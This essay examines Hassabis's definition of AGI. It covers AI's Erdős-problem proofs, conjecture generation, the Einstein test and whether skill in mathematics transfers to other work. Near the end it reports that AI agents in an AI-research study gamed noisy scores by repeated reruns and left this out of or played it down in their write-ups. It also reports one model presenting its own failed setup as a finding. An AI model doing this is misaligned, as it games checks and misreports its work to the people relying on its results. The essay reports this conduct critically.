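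The philosopher Tim Maudlin objected to judging intelligence by results at all. In principle, an enormous look-up table could store a suitable answer to every possible question, and nobody would call it intelligent. We trust a person's answers as a sign of intelligence partly because we know they came from an ordinary human brain.

Maudlin's objection matters to the question of whether machines really think, but it doesn't favour Hassabis's definition over the others. Hassabis also judges a system by what it can do, and a big enough table could in principle contain a new theory of physics too. In practice, open problems offer some protection against stored answers, since nobody can store a proof that hasn't been found, though a model may have seen a forgotten solution in its training data.

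### Do companies choose definitions that suit them?

Hassabis had complained to Kantrowitz about AGI becoming a marketing term. By September, Altman was calling it an "irrelevant marketing term", according to Information Age, while OpenAI's president, Brockman, was using it to launch a product. AGI once had legal consequences for OpenAI under an earlier agreement with Microsoft, but Brockman said no contract depended on the term any more. Hendrycks and colleagues mention reports that the two companies had considered counting an AI as AGI once it could earn $100 billion in profit, which would measure commercial success rather than intelligence.

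Google also has an interest in a strict definition, which lets Hassabis deny that a rival has reached AGI first. He includes physical intelligence in his definition and thinks AGI will need world models, and Google works on both. In the same interview, he remarked that Anthropic makes no image or world models and concentrates on coding and language. His definition makes Google's broad research look like better preparation for AGI than Anthropic's narrower focus.

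Hassabis suggested that OpenAI's interest in advertising was a sign that it didn't really expect AGI soon. This is a weak argument from someone at Google, which earns most of its money from advertising and was saying by September that AGI was close (Constantin, 2026, *Google DeepMind launches the DeepMind Institute*).

People outside the big laboratories aren't necessarily neutral either. LeCun left Meta to found a company that develops world models, Kahn notes, so he benefits if investors believe that language models are a dead end. Chen and colleagues complain more broadly that industry leaders often demand perfect reliability or revolutionary discoveries because those would be profitable. Their complaint applies to Hassabis at least as much as to OpenAI.

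None of this shows that his definition is wrong, and there is some evidence that he holds it sincerely. Cheng reports that he still required the full range of human abilities and original thinking in October, after OpenAI had claimed AGI and his own forecast had become much shorter. A weaker definition would have made it easier for Google to make a similar claim. But OpenAI had already made its announcement, so Google would have gained less by copying it than by disputing it.

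The work of Hassabis's colleagues is better evidence that the definition isn't simply company policy. Legg, Morris and Burnell all work at Google DeepMind, and have all published or described standards that an AI could meet without being a genius. Burnell and colleagues also want private tests and independent third-party audits of the results. This would make it harder for any company, including theirs, to pick a definition after seeing how its latest model did.

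## Is solving a problem different from inventing one?

Proving a conjecture and proposing one are different kinds of work, but neither is always the greater achievement. Since the 1980s, computer programs have proposed conjectures that mathematicians thought worth proving. Nobody has shown that a machine can pose a question as important as the Riemann hypothesis. It would be hard to tell if one had, because mathematicians can take years to learn how much a question matters.

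Hassabis explained his view most fully in a published conversation with a Google colleague, *AI as the Ultimate Tool for Science* (Hassabis and Manyika, 2026). He said "asking the right question is the hardest part of science" and that today's AI lacks "true creativity". It can solve a difficult problem, he said, but it can't come up with a "beautiful or meaningful conjecture" such as the Riemann hypothesis, a claim about the pattern of the prime numbers.

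### Four kinds of mathematical work

Mathematicians do at least four different things, which this contrast between solving and inventing doesn't fully distinguish. They prove statements that somebody has already made. They find constructions, objects with properties that nobody was sure could occur together. They also propose conjectures, as Erdős did for most of the entries in Bloom's catalogue, and create concepts.

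In the 1820s and 1830s, Niels Henrik Abel and Évariste Galois both showed that no general formula solves every equation of the fifth degree. Abel gave a direct proof. Galois studied the symmetries of an equation's solutions. His approach explained which equations have such a formula and led to a new concept, the group. According to *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026), mathematicians have essentially forgotten Abel's proof, while Galois's framework transformed algebra.

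| Activity | Human example | In the AlphaProof Nexus study |
|---|---|---|
| Proving a stated claim | Abel's proof | problems 125, 138, 152 and 741(i) |
| Finding a construction | Ruzsa's counterexample for problem 26 | problems 12(i), 12(ii), 26, 741(ii) and 846; the step schedule |
| Proposing a conjecture | Erdős's questions | only lemmas within proofs |
| Creating a concept | Galois's use of symmetry | none |

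AlphaProof Nexus starts from a Lean file that contains the question, so all nine Erdős results are answers to questions people had asked. But five of them required a construction, and the one for problem 846 is inventive.

The agent needed an infinite set of points in which every finite part has a large share with no three on a line, but which isn't a union of finitely many sets with no three on a line. Tsoukalas and colleagues report that the agent took a fast-growing sequence of numbers and turned each pair of them, a and b, into a point:

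```
(a + b, a² + ab + b²)
```

For example, the numbers 1, 10 and 100 form three pairs, which give the points (11, 111), (101, 10101) and (110, 11100). These lie on a line with slope 111, which is 1 + 10 + 100. The same thing happens with any three numbers in the sequence, and if the sequence grows fast enough, no other three points line up.

This turns a question about lines into one about triangles in a network, where each number is a dot and each point is a link between two dots. Three points are on a line exactly when their links form a triangle. In any finite network, one can divide the dots into two groups so that at least half of the links run between the groups, and those links contain no triangle. So from any finite set of the points, one can choose at least half with no three on a line. But by Ramsey's theorem, if one sorts all the links between infinitely many dots into finitely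 many classes, some class contains a triangle. The whole set therefore can't be a union of finitely many sets that each have no three points on a line.

Both facts about networks are standard. The invention is the formula that connects them to points and lines, though the answer also follows from earlier published work.

The step schedule that the agent found for an optimisation method is also a construction, and a more practical one. Earlier researchers had analysed the method by approximating its steps with continuous motion, whereas the agent's proof deals with the steps directly. Others have since extended the result.

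The team didn't ask for conjectures or concepts, so the lack of them doesn't show that Gemini can't produce them. The agent does conjecture in a small way. When it proposed the lemma about gaps in problem 125, it guessed that the lemma was true and useful before it had a proof. But a lemma only has to help with the proof at hand, while mathematicians value a great conjecture for what it does for a whole field.

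### Is proving the lesser achievement?

Historically, neither inventing a problem nor solving one has always been the greater achievement. Pierre de Fermat wrote his Last Theorem in the margin of a book in the 1630s, and Andrew Wiles needed a large body of twentieth-century theory to prove it in the 1990s. Few people would consider Fermat's note a greater achievement than Wiles's proof.

Many mathematicians nevertheless agree with Hassabis that proving is only part of a mathematician's job. In *First Proof Second Batch*, a test of AI systems on unpublished research problems, Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) write that finding interesting conjectures and the right definitions is at least as important as proving things. Tao (2026), in *Mathematics in the age of AI*, likewise says theory building is "of at least equal significance" to problem solving.

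David Bessis, a mathematician who left research to found a machine-learning company, goes further. *The fall of the theorem economy* (Bessis, 2026) begins with a line from the geometer Bill Thurston: "The product of mathematics is clarity and understanding. Not theorems, by themselves." Bessis's example is Theorem 0.5 in a paper he never submitted to a journal. The hard part was sensing that something like it should be true and finding definitions that made it easy to express. He knew the theorem was true as soon as he thought of it, working out the exact statement was easy, and the proof took only a few pages.

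Other mathematicians adopted Bessis's definitions, and the ideas appeared in a 700-page book. But he owes his reputation to a different paper, which used one of the definitions to settle a well-known conjecture. He calls the David who proved that theorem a "social parasite" of the David who wrote the definitions, whom he considers a much better mathematician.

His story supports Hassabis against anyone who measures mathematics by counting theorems. It also undermines Hassabis's own ranking, because in this case the achievement was the concepts, and proposing the statement was no harder than proving it. *Assessing LLMs' mathematical abilities requires understanding the various mechanisms of mathematical creativity* (2026) suggests that proofs still have more prestige because, for a long time, they were probably the only way to check intuitions on a large scale.

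If the purpose of a proof is understanding, AI's proofs may offer less of it than human ones. A proof can be shortened by proving a useful idea once and then reusing it. *Studying proof data with proof theory* (Aryal, 2026) measured how much of this possible shortening Lean proofs achieved. In 96 projects from OpenAI's library of AI-written mathematics, the figure was 31%, compared with 73% in Mathlib. Excluding proofs that call automated tactics, the figures were 55% and 86%. Mathlib is a demanding standard, since its contributors write and revise it for other people to build on, and a short proof isn't always an enlightening one. But 40% of OpenAI's proofs were longer with their intermediate claims than without them, compared with 13% in Mathlib.

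Some AI proofs contain new ideas. On three of the ten problems that Abouzaid and colleagues set, AI systems found arguments that differed from the human solutions, and one of these arguments impressed the expert referees. But the systems did best when a problem resembled something already in the literature.

Solving a hard enough problem may even require inventing concepts. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) describes an "AlphaZero Test" proposed by the number theorist Peter Sarnak, in which a theorem prover would have to decide a conjecture of Ramanujan's from its elementary statement, without any outside data or theory. Pierre Deligne proved the conjecture in the 1970s using deep ideas from geometry that others had developed over decades. A system that proved it alone would have to recreate such ideas or find a way around them, and Lean could still check the result. Proving a stated claim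 can therefore be evidence of invention, depending on what the prover started with.

### Programs that propose conjectures

Computers were making conjectures long before language models existed. *MECA* (Long, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) lists a 1976 system among the early ones that invented concepts and proposed conjectures. According to *Conjecture of TxGraffiti* (2021), Siemion Fajtlowicz's Graffiti was the first program whose conjectures led to published research. It dealt with graphs, which are networks of points joined by links. A program of this kind stores example graphs with numbers that describe them, looks for inequalities between those numbers that hold in every example, and proposes them as general rules.

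One of Graffiti's conjectures compares two such numbers. The independence number is the size of the largest group of points with no links among them. To find the residue, one first lists how many links each point has, from largest to smallest. One then deletes the largest number, d, subtracts 1 from each of the next d numbers, puts the list back in order, and repeats until only zeros are left. The residue is the number of zeros. For four points in a row, the list 2, 2, 1, 1 becomes 1, 1, 0 and then 0, 0, so the residue is 2, and the independence number is also 2. Graffiti's conjecture, which *In Reverie Together* (2025) recounts, was that the residue is never larger than the independence number. This is surprising because the residue doesn't depend on which points the links connect. The mathematicians Favaron, Mahéo and Saclé later proved it.

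AlphaProof Nexus proved another Graffiti conjecture, which that program had generated 30 years earlier, in 1996. It is about spanning trees, which keep just enough of a graph's links to connect all the points without loops. The leaves of a tree are the points with only one link. The conjecture bounds how many leaves a spanning tree can have, based on how many neighbours of a single point can have no links to one another. In July 2026, *Average Local Independence and the Spanning-Tree Leaf Number* gave a proof of a similar Graffiti conjecture that uses an average over all points.

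Tsoukalas and colleagues also used AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system that improves programs by varying them and keeping the best, to develop new conjectures. They started from the graph reconstruction conjecture, one of the oldest open problems in graph theory. According to this conjecture, any graph with at least three points can be identified from the collection of smaller graphs produced by deleting each point in turn. AlphaEvolve's experiments helped the team formulate two variants for graphs whose points fall into two groups, with links only between the groups. The experiments also helped them formulate a procedure for rebuilding the whole graph. AlphaProof Nexus proved one variant. It produced only partial proofs for the procedure, but these helped the team simplify the conjectures.

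*PatternMiner* (Zeng, Hasan and colleagues, 2026), which appeared in November, described a more ambitious system. It gave a language model five broad problems from a well-known list by the mathematician Richard Stanley. For each problem, the model generated examples, trained a small model to predict some feature of them, studied what the small model had learned, and turned this into a conjecture. It then searched for counterexamples, revised the conjecture and tried to prove it. The system obtained new results on four of the five problems, including a theorem that settled two conjectures by other researchers. It also rediscovered several known results and refuted some of its own guesses.

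The researchers had to step in at a decisive point in the work on one problem. It concerned tests that use only some of a geometric problem's dimensions to show that a certain count is zero. PatternMiner found a case that needed five dimensions, then looked for one that needed six, and then seven. Zeng and colleagues saw that the examples could lead to a general theorem and told it to look for a construction that would work for every size. PatternMiner then proved that no fixed number of dimensions is always enough.

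These conjectures are useful to specialists, but they are all on topics that people chose, and none is nearly as important as the Riemann hypothesis. AI may close this gap. In July 2026, Jacob Tsimerman, who won a Fields Medal that year, predicted that AI would be superhuman at mathematics within a few years and would propose new conjectures and definitions as well as proofs.

### Why good questions are hard to score

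Lean can check whether a proof is correct, and AlphaProof learned from this kind of feedback. No program can similarly check whether a question is fruitful. In a discussion with Manyika, Hassabis names three things that make a problem suitable for today's AI: a huge space of possibilities, enough data or a simulator to learn from, and a clear objective. Conjecturing has a huge space of possibilities and plenty of old conjectures to learn from, but no clear objective.

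*Mapping Mathematical Hardness* (2026) lists criteria for a good conjecture, including that it should uncover mathematical structure and be important enough to "spark new research". It only becomes clear later whether a conjecture has sparked research, which is far too slow for training a model on millions of attempts.

Developers therefore use substitutes that a computer can check. In *LLM Framework for Discovering Major Mathematical Conjectures*, Wong, Zeng and colleagues (2026) wanted to generate questions that could reorganise a whole field. They used Lean to check that each of their 20 candidates was well formed, didn't follow directly from a theorem in the library and was too hard for an automatic tactic. All 20 passed. But the claim that infinitely many pairs of primes are exactly 1,000,002 apart would also pass, and it is only an old conjecture with a new number. Wong and colleagues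 also rated the candidates for novelty and potential significance, but these ratings are predictions and may be wrong.

Long and colleagues use critic agents to reject restatements and superficial variations. Each of their 100 generated problems comes with a partial argument and a precise account of what remains to be proved. They then ran automated provers on the problems, and the provers failed to solve many of them. This is good evidence that the problems aren't trivial, but a problem can be very hard without anyone caring about the answer.

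A model trained on such substitutes would probably learn to exploit them. Tao warns of this by citing Goodhart's law, which says that when a measure becomes a target, it "ceases to be a good measure". Something similar already happens when AI solves problems. In *Beyond Selected Breakthroughs* (2026), GPT models tried 200 conjectures sampled from recent papers and proposed counterexamples to 70 and proofs of 55. Some of the counterexamples worked only because the conjecture's author had forgotten to state a condition. They answered the question as written but added little to mathematics.

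Abouzaid and colleagues said in June that they had no concrete proposal for an experiment to measure how well AI produces interesting conjectures, definitions or frameworks, so they tested only proofs. Much of the evidence about AI in mathematics concerns proofs because people know how to grade them.

### The Einstein test

Hassabis's proposed test avoids the long wait by using a discovery already known to be important. In the conversation with Manyika, he suggested training a system with a knowledge cut-off of 1910 and seeing whether it could come up with general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, as Einstein did in 1915. "For now, the answer is clearly no," he said. In February 2026 he put the cut-off at 1911, according to the Asia Business Daily's *DeepMind CEO* (2026). In another version the cut-off is 1901, so the training data would also exclude special relativity, Einstein's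 1905 theory of space and time.

The cut-off year greatly affects how much a model would have to invent. *LLMs can't jump* (Zahavy, 2026) retraces Einstein's route to general relativity. In 1907 Einstein had what he later called his "happiest thought", that acceleration mimics gravity, and he published it that year. A model with a cut-off of 1910 or 1911 could start from that idea and special relativity, but it would still have to find the right mathematics of curved space and the equations of the theory. That took Einstein until November 1915, partly because he and Marcel Grossmann had mistakenly rejected a nearly correct version two years earlier. A model with a 1901 cut-off would have to come up with the starting ideas as well.

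Zahavy, who also works at Google DeepMind, thinks the main obstacle is coming up with the starting ideas. He argues that a current language model could plausibly derive general relativity from Einstein's assumptions but couldn't invent them. There was hardly any data to suggest that a new theory was needed. Newton's laws were extremely accurate, and astronomers blamed their one known failure, a small drift in Mercury's orbit, on an undiscovered planet. A system that only looks for patterns in data would have had no reason to replace Newton's laws.

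But Einstein had another reason, which was that Newton's gravity acted at a distance and so didn't fit with the newer theories of electric and magnetic fields. Zahavy concedes that an AI could plausibly find this contradiction by searching the scientific literature. He argues that language models are "structurally incapable" of the next step because of how they work, but he offers no experiment in which one failed at it.

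Hassabis's companion test is whether AI could invent a game "as elegant as Go". In 2016 his company's program AlphaGo found a move that went against centuries of human strategy, but people had invented the game. Part of Go's depth can be measured. Its few simple rules produce about 10¹⁷⁰ positions, and programs could be trained on a new game to see how long they keep finding better strategies. But a bigger board would add positions without making the game better, and nobody has a way to score elegance. Players have also had more than two thousand years to discover how good Go is, so this test, unlike the Einstein test, would take a long time to judge.

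### Models trained only on old text

Telling a current model to forget relativity wouldn't work. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) describes an experiment with a model that has 20 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a neural network. The model had to pick which of two explanations reinterpreted the evidence, for example Einstein's or that of Hendrik Lorentz, who kept the older idea of an ether. It was right 87% of the time when the real names were included and 48% when they were disguised, which is no better than guessing. The exception was relativity, which the model got right every time, even in disguise, because the formula made it recognizable.

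Memory doesn't explain the whole drop, because accuracy also fell from 83% to 25% on two made-up episodes that can't have been in the model's training data. The names must have helped in other ways too. Still, the result for relativity shows how hard it is to hide a famous discovery from a model trained on accounts of it.

A fairer test requires a new model trained only on old text. One such model, *GPT-1905*, has 3.29 billion parameters and was trained on about 40 billion tokens (short pieces of text, often whole words) from books and newspapers published before 1905. That text includes Lorentz's theory but not special relativity. *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, April 2026) presents a model with 13 billion parameters, trained on 260 billion tokens of English text from before 1931, which was the largest such model they knew of. Its cut-off is too late for relativity, but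 they suggest testing it on later inventions, such as Alan Turing's 1936 paper on computation.

They have tried one simpler task that nobody in 1930 could have done, writing Python programs based on a few examples. Talkie managed only one-line programs and small changes to the examples. In the best case, it was given a function that encoded a message by moving each letter five places forward, and it wrote the decoder by changing a plus sign to a minus. A model of the same design trained on web text did far better.

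Later text also leaked into the training data. Talkie's output includes facts about Franklin Roosevelt's presidency, which began in 1933, and about the United Nations and the division of Germany. Such leaks can come from wrongly dated documents, or from modern introductions and footnotes in old books. Levine and colleagues also used present-day Claude models to train talkie to hold a conversation, which influenced its behavior.

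*A Language Model from 1913* (2026) presents a way to measure leakage, using questions about 2,344 events between 1700 and 2025. If a model can recall events from after its cut-off, its training data includes later text. But a model could show little leakage on these questions and still not be clean enough for the Einstein test, since one modern preface to an old physics book might contain the crucial idea.

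There isn't much old text either, and most of it exists only as scans. Levine and colleagues found that models learned only 30% as efficiently from ordinary machine transcriptions as from human ones. Simple cleaning raised that to about 70%. Newer transcription software makes fewer mistakes but sometimes inserts modern facts. Levine and colleagues estimate that they could collect more than a trillion tokens, enough for a model about as capable as the original ChatGPT of 2022, though an earlier cut-off would leave less text.

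The existing models are also weak at writing their own answers, and the test requires them to write a new theory. In *Chronologic*, Underwood, Qiu and colleagues (2026) found that models trained only on historical text did best when they were scored on how likely they rated answers that fit the period. They couldn't compete with commercial models when they had to write the answers themselves.

### What one success or failure would show

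If one of these models failed the test, that would show very little. AlphaProof Nexus solved none of its nine problems when the team replaced Gemini 3.1 Pro with a smaller model, so a weak model's failure isn't evidence of what a strong one could do with the same literature. Nearly every physicist of 1911 also had access to the literature Einstein used and didn't find general relativity, so highly intelligent people can fail the test too.

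A success would be far more impressive, but its significance would depend on how the test was run. If the researchers asked the model to extend relativity to accelerating observers, they would have given it the question, and Hassabis considers coming up with the question the hardest part. If they let it write 10,000 theories, they might recognise the right one only because they already knew the answer. In 1915 Einstein had to decide for himself which of his equations to believe. A convincing success would need a vague prompt, a model that picked its own best theory, and strong evidence that the answer had not leaked to the model. Repeating the test with other discoveries would also help.

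Hassabis hasn't been consistent about how much a success would prove. In the Asia Business Daily's account, he said a system that passed would be AGI. But he told Manyika that he would want several examples of invention before a system could "start even being a candidate", followed by exhaustive testing for flaws. The stricter standard is better, because a single discovery could be largely due to luck or leakage, and it would be little evidence of abilities outside physics.

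### Has he moved the goalposts?

Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician who writes about the risks of AI, objects to the demand that AI come up with great questions. In late November 2026, less than a week after news broke that AI had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a fellow researcher told him that AI wasn't truly creative because it had never come up with a question as great as that one. In *On creativity, the Riemann hypothesis, powers of two and the death machine*, Häggström (2026) calls this moving the goalposts. He adds that AI can't meet the standard "almost by definition", because a question takes years to become that prestigious, and the best models had been capable of independent research in mathematics for less than a year.

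The Riemann hypothesis is a good example of this delay. Bernhard Riemann mentioned it almost in passing in a paper of 1859. Forty-one years later, in 1900, David Hilbert put it on his famous list of problems for the new century.

It may be fair to accuse Häggström's colleague of moving the goalposts, but not Hassabis. In 2025 he was already asking for AI that could come up with relativity and invent Go, and at Davos in January he asked for a breakthrough conjecture. He set this standard before AlphaProof Nexus was public and long before the autumn results, and he hasn't raised it since.

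Häggström's point about time applies to Hassabis's requirement if a conjecture has to be as famous as Riemann's. But Hassabis also described the requirement as a conjecture "that mathematicians agree is super meaningful", and specialists don't need 40 years to form an opinion. They could compare new conjectures by people and machines without knowing which were which. They would sometimes misjudge what will matter in the long run, but AI could pass or fail such a test now.

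## Does skill in mathematics carry over to other work?

Skill in mathematics partly carries over to other work. Training a language model on mathematics can make it better at programming and science questions, and the general models that prove theorems are also improving quickly at ordinary paid work. But mathematics suits AI unusually well because a computer can check a formal proof exactly. Models still do much worse at work that only a person can judge, so a solved Erdős problem is weak evidence of how well a model would do as a designer, lawyer or researcher.

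### Why a reliable check matters so much

A verifiable task is one whose answer somebody can check cheaply and reliably. Formal proof is an extreme case, because Lean does the checking. A system can therefore fail nearly every time and still end up with a proof. If each attempt has a 1% chance of success and the attempts are independent, then

```
chance of at least one success in 100 attempts = 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63%
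```

After 300 attempts the chance is about 95%. The simplest version of AlphaProof Nexus, which rarely solved problem 125, was in roughly this position.

Real attempts aren't fully independent. If a model lacks an idea that the proof needs, it may fail thousands of times for the same reason. This is probably why many of the 344 unsolved Erdős statements stayed unsolved through long searches.

The 63% chance of at least one correct attempt is also useless without a way to identify the correct one. Suppose a judge is right 95% of the time, whether an attempt is correct or not, and on average one attempt in 100 is correct. The judge will probably accept the correct attempt, but will also accept about five of the 99 wrong ones, so only about one in six accepted attempts is correct. Checking the proofs with Lean almost eliminates this problem.

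A lawyer can't produce a legal brief this way. Software can confirm that the cases cited in the brief exist, but a court decides whether the argument is persuasive, and the court reads only one version. A business plan may take years to succeed or fail, and a good plan can still fail through bad luck.

Even the spreadsheet behind a business plan is hard to mark automatically. *MBABench-2.0* (2026) tests AI agents that build financial spreadsheets. The spreadsheets must have correct final calculations and follow the conventions that professional modellers learn. An AI judge applies these criteria, and the pass rule allows a limited number of violations, partly because the judge sometimes makes mistakes.

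A reliable check also helps with training. When a program can mark the answers, developers can run millions of rounds of reinforcement learning without paying people to read them. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an MIT Technology Review article, credits this method with the gains in coding and mathematics. The method is harder to use when success is vague or slow to confirm, as when choosing a new research direction.

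### What training on mathematics does to other skills

Models could therefore simply have had more effective practice in mathematics than in other fields. Whether this practice helps elsewhere is a question of transfer, which is when training on one kind of task improves performance on another.

Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, tested more than 20 models tuned for reasoning. For most of the models that did well in mathematics, the gains did not carry over to other fields. Gains carried over more in models tuned with reinforcement learning than in models trained to imitate worked solutions. But the models also differed in size, design and training data, so this comparison couldn't show whether the training method caused the difference.

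They then ran a controlled experiment. They took one model with 14 billion parameters, Qwen3-14B-Base, and trained two copies on the same mathematics questions. One copy learned to imitate correct solutions from a larger model. The other wrote its own solutions and received a reward when the final answer was right. (They also trained a copy on shorter solutions without the larger model's long reasoning, which did worse at mathematics.) These are some of the scores, in percent:

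| Test | Subject | Before | After imitation | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | competition mathematics | 13.0 | 52.0 | 55.7 |
| GPQA | advanced science | 42.6 | 55.9 | 57.7 |
| LiveCodeBench | programming | 29.7 | 21.9 | 40.6 |
| ACPBench | planning | 10.7 | 68.6 | 65.4 |
| HeadQA | medicine | 37.6 | 34.8 | 40.2 |
| CoQA | questions in a conversation | 10.0 | 1.7 | 28.2 |
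| MC-TACO | common sense about time | 67.7 | 38.2 | 74.0 |
| IFEval | following instructions | 69.2 | 42.3 | 70.0 |

The copy trained by imitation became much better at mathematics but worse at programming, conversation and following instructions. The copy trained with reinforcement learning improved on every test in the table, though its training covered only mathematics.

Huan and colleagues offer an explanation based on how much each method changed the model. Reinforcement learning altered the model's internal activity and choice of words much less than imitation did. On mathematics problems, the use of logical words such as "but" and "so" shifted most. Imitation also shifted the use of many words unrelated to the task.

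Their transfer index is the average relative gain on other tests divided by the average relative gain in mathematics. For tests that need little reasoning, the index was 29% after reinforcement learning and −41% after imitation. The 29% overstates the typical gain, because most of it comes from CoQA, where the score nearly tripled from a very low start. Without CoQA, the figure would be about 5%. Similarly, the index for other reasoning tasks would fall from 80% to about 15% without the planning test. The untrained model may have scored very low on these two tests partly because it didn't answer in the expected form. If so, some of the improvement was in giving answers in that form rather than in planning or conversation.

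The experiment is good evidence that practice in mathematics can help with other work, but unevenly. The model gained 43 points on competition problems, 11 in programming, under three in medicine and less than one in following instructions. It was small by current standards, and the researchers rewarded it for correct final answers, not for Lean proofs.

Transfer is also hard to detect in the models that solve Erdős problems, because their developers train them on code, documents, images and much else besides mathematics. If a new model is better at both theorems and spreadsheets, training on mathematics may have helped with the spreadsheets, or the developer may have trained it on both.

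### Hard for people, easy for models

The assumption that anyone who can do very hard mathematics can also do easier things is much weaker for language models than for people. *Measuring the Partial-Credit Gap* (2026) compares models with human candidates on 18 Vietnamese state exams. Mathematics was the hardest exam for people, who averaged 4.78 out of 10, but the model Qwen3.5-27B scored 10.

Ranking all 18 exams by human marks and then by that model's marks gives two almost unrelated orders, with a correlation of 0.04 (1 would mean identical orders and 0 no relationship). For five commercial models, the correlations ranged from −0.14 to 0.22, and none was statistically significant. Human difficulty was therefore a poor guide to what else a model could do. The models weren't necessarily bad at the exams that people found easy, because a model could do well on all 18 and still have a different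 order of difficulty.

Freelance work has a similar pattern. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tests AI on real paid projects in fields such as architecture, product design, video, audio and data analysis. Human evaluators compare the AI's work with a paid professional's work for the same brief. The score is the share of projects on which the AI's work is at least as good.

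The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that models were no less successful on this test at projects that had taken a professional longer. Current models can finish in minutes some digital art or coding that would take a person hours, but they can't reliably transcribe music or try out a real-time game, which a skilled person can do quickly.

### From 2.5% to 41.3% of freelance projects

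The best agent managed only 2.5% of the projects when the index appeared in October 2025. Scores have risen quickly since then:

| Model | Projects done at least as well as by the professional |
|---|---|
| Best agent in October 2025 | 2.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.2% |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2, November 2026 | 41.3% |

The last figure comes from Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), which also gives about 21% for GPT-6 Astra. Little in the index resembles a theorem, so this rise is the best evidence that AI's progress in 2026 extended beyond mathematics and code.

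Better models account for only part of the improvement. For the tests of GPT-5.5, Opus 4.8 and Fable 5, the Center for AI Safety gave the agents a Linux desktop with more than 30 professional applications and up to 24 hours per project. It also added a critic, a separate agent that reviewed the work as a demanding client would and sent it back for revision. The budget was $50 per project, or $150 for the more expensive Fable 5. Earlier agents had weaker support, so it is uncertain how much the models themselves improved.

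The Center's published examples also show how much a human judge notices. One client wanted a floor plan and realistic pictures of a redesigned bathroom. GPT-5.5 delivered a good-looking picture, but it had used an image generator, and the 3D model that the picture was supposed to be made from was a crude, untextured shape. Fable 5's design for an engagement ring was much better than earlier attempts, but the prongs holding the stone were still unprofessional. A client would not have accepted any of the three Fable 5 projects in the examples as finished work.

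An automated judge would make the index much cheaper to run, so the Center built one. It was an agent that opened both sets of files and decided whether a client would accept the AI's work. The Center adjusted it to match human verdicts on four older models and then tried it on two new ones:

| Model | Human verdict | Automated judge |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 6.25% | 17.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.33% | 18.8% |

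At most 35% of the GPT-5.5 projects the judge accepted could have been good enough. A system that made 100 versions of a floor plan and kept the one this judge rated highest could easily keep a fake. The judge ranked the models in nearly the right order, so it may still be useful for tracking progress. But like the models it was judging, it had trouble operating design software, and discovering that the bathroom picture is fake requires opening the 3D file.

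### When every answer has to be right

Repeated attempts help a system that needs only one correct proof, but when somebody relies on every answer, each additional answer adds another chance of error. A model that is right 97% of the time will get four independent answers all right only about 89% of the time.

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) measures this kind of reliability with 544 questions that are easy for people. One shows a picture and asks how many of the coffee mugs in front have no steam rising from them. Another asks for the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign. The questions come in groups of four closely related versions.

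The best five of the 18 models answered between 96% and 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. They passed every family of questions when one success in four tries was enough, but their average fell to 85.8% when they had to succeed consistently across repeated tries and related versions. For the least consistent of the 18 models, the gap between these two ways of scoring was 80 percentage points.

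Success in mathematics is measured by something closer to the generous score. A proof search counts as a success however many attempts fail before one works, which is fair because the failed attempts do no harm. But a bookkeeping agent that made an error in one account out of seven would be a liability.

Images caused 73% of the wrong answers, and more reasoning time helped the models much less with images than with text and symbols. Writing a Lean proof doesn't require sight, so a model can have this weakness and still be excellent at formal mathematics. The weakness matters a great deal for definitions of AGI that require breadth.

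### Office work at Epoch AI

Epoch AI tested models on its own staff's work, such as coding, graphic design and planning research projects. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) marked the results against the standards they would apply to an employee. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra did best, each meeting 65% of the criteria on average. The work on every task would still have needed revision or been sent back to its author.

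The models did better on clearly defined tasks, such as data analysis, than on tasks that required judgment. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the limit on answer length so low that 22% of the runs couldn't return any answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models it was studying. Nothing in the experiment flagged this mistake, whereas Lean would report a comparable one in mathematics as an error.

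Of the two models, only GPT-6 Astra had solved any of the hard Erdős problems on Adamczewski and Bloom's benchmark. That small difference in mathematics was no guide to which model would be more useful in Epoch AI's office.

*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports a later round of tests on six models, including the two that lead Epoch AI's index of general capabilities. None met the standard for an employee, so a model can have a high general score and still fall short on every kind of work tested. The standard is strict, though, and a model can be very helpful without meeting it.

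### Can agents do AI research?

Research is a particularly relevant comparison because it combines work that can be checked, such as writing code that runs, with decisions that nobody can check at the time. Two studies in 2026 tested agents on AI research.

Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, gave agents 3,000 hours of computation on graphics chips (GPUs) to invent a new way to train a language model. They compared the results with a human technique from a recent paper that neither GPT-5.6 Sol nor Claude Fable 5 had seen. In that technique, a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. GPT-5.6 Sol's method achieved at most 35% of the human technique's gain, but it made training much slower. Adjusted for training time, the figure was 15%. The useful part of the method seemed to come from existing work. Fable 5's method didn't improve performance.

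Each training run in this study produced a score, so the agents could measure their progress. But the scores varied randomly, and both agents exploited this by repeating nearly identical runs and keeping the best. If the variation follows a bell curve, the best of ten runs of a useless method will on average score about 1.5 standard deviations above the method's true level. Fable 5 wrote in its notes that the reruns were "purely to fish for better checkpoints", meaning saved versions of the model. It barely mentioned the reruns in its write-up, and Sol left them out of its own.

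This is the same strategy that works so well in mathematics, but here a lucky result can pass the check. Lean won't accept a false proof no matter how many times the search is rerun, but a useless method can look good if the experiment is repeated enough times. A score alone therefore doesn't make a task verifiable in the sense that matters here.

Two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1, were probably trained on the human paper but still failed to match its result, so carrying out a known idea was difficult for them too.

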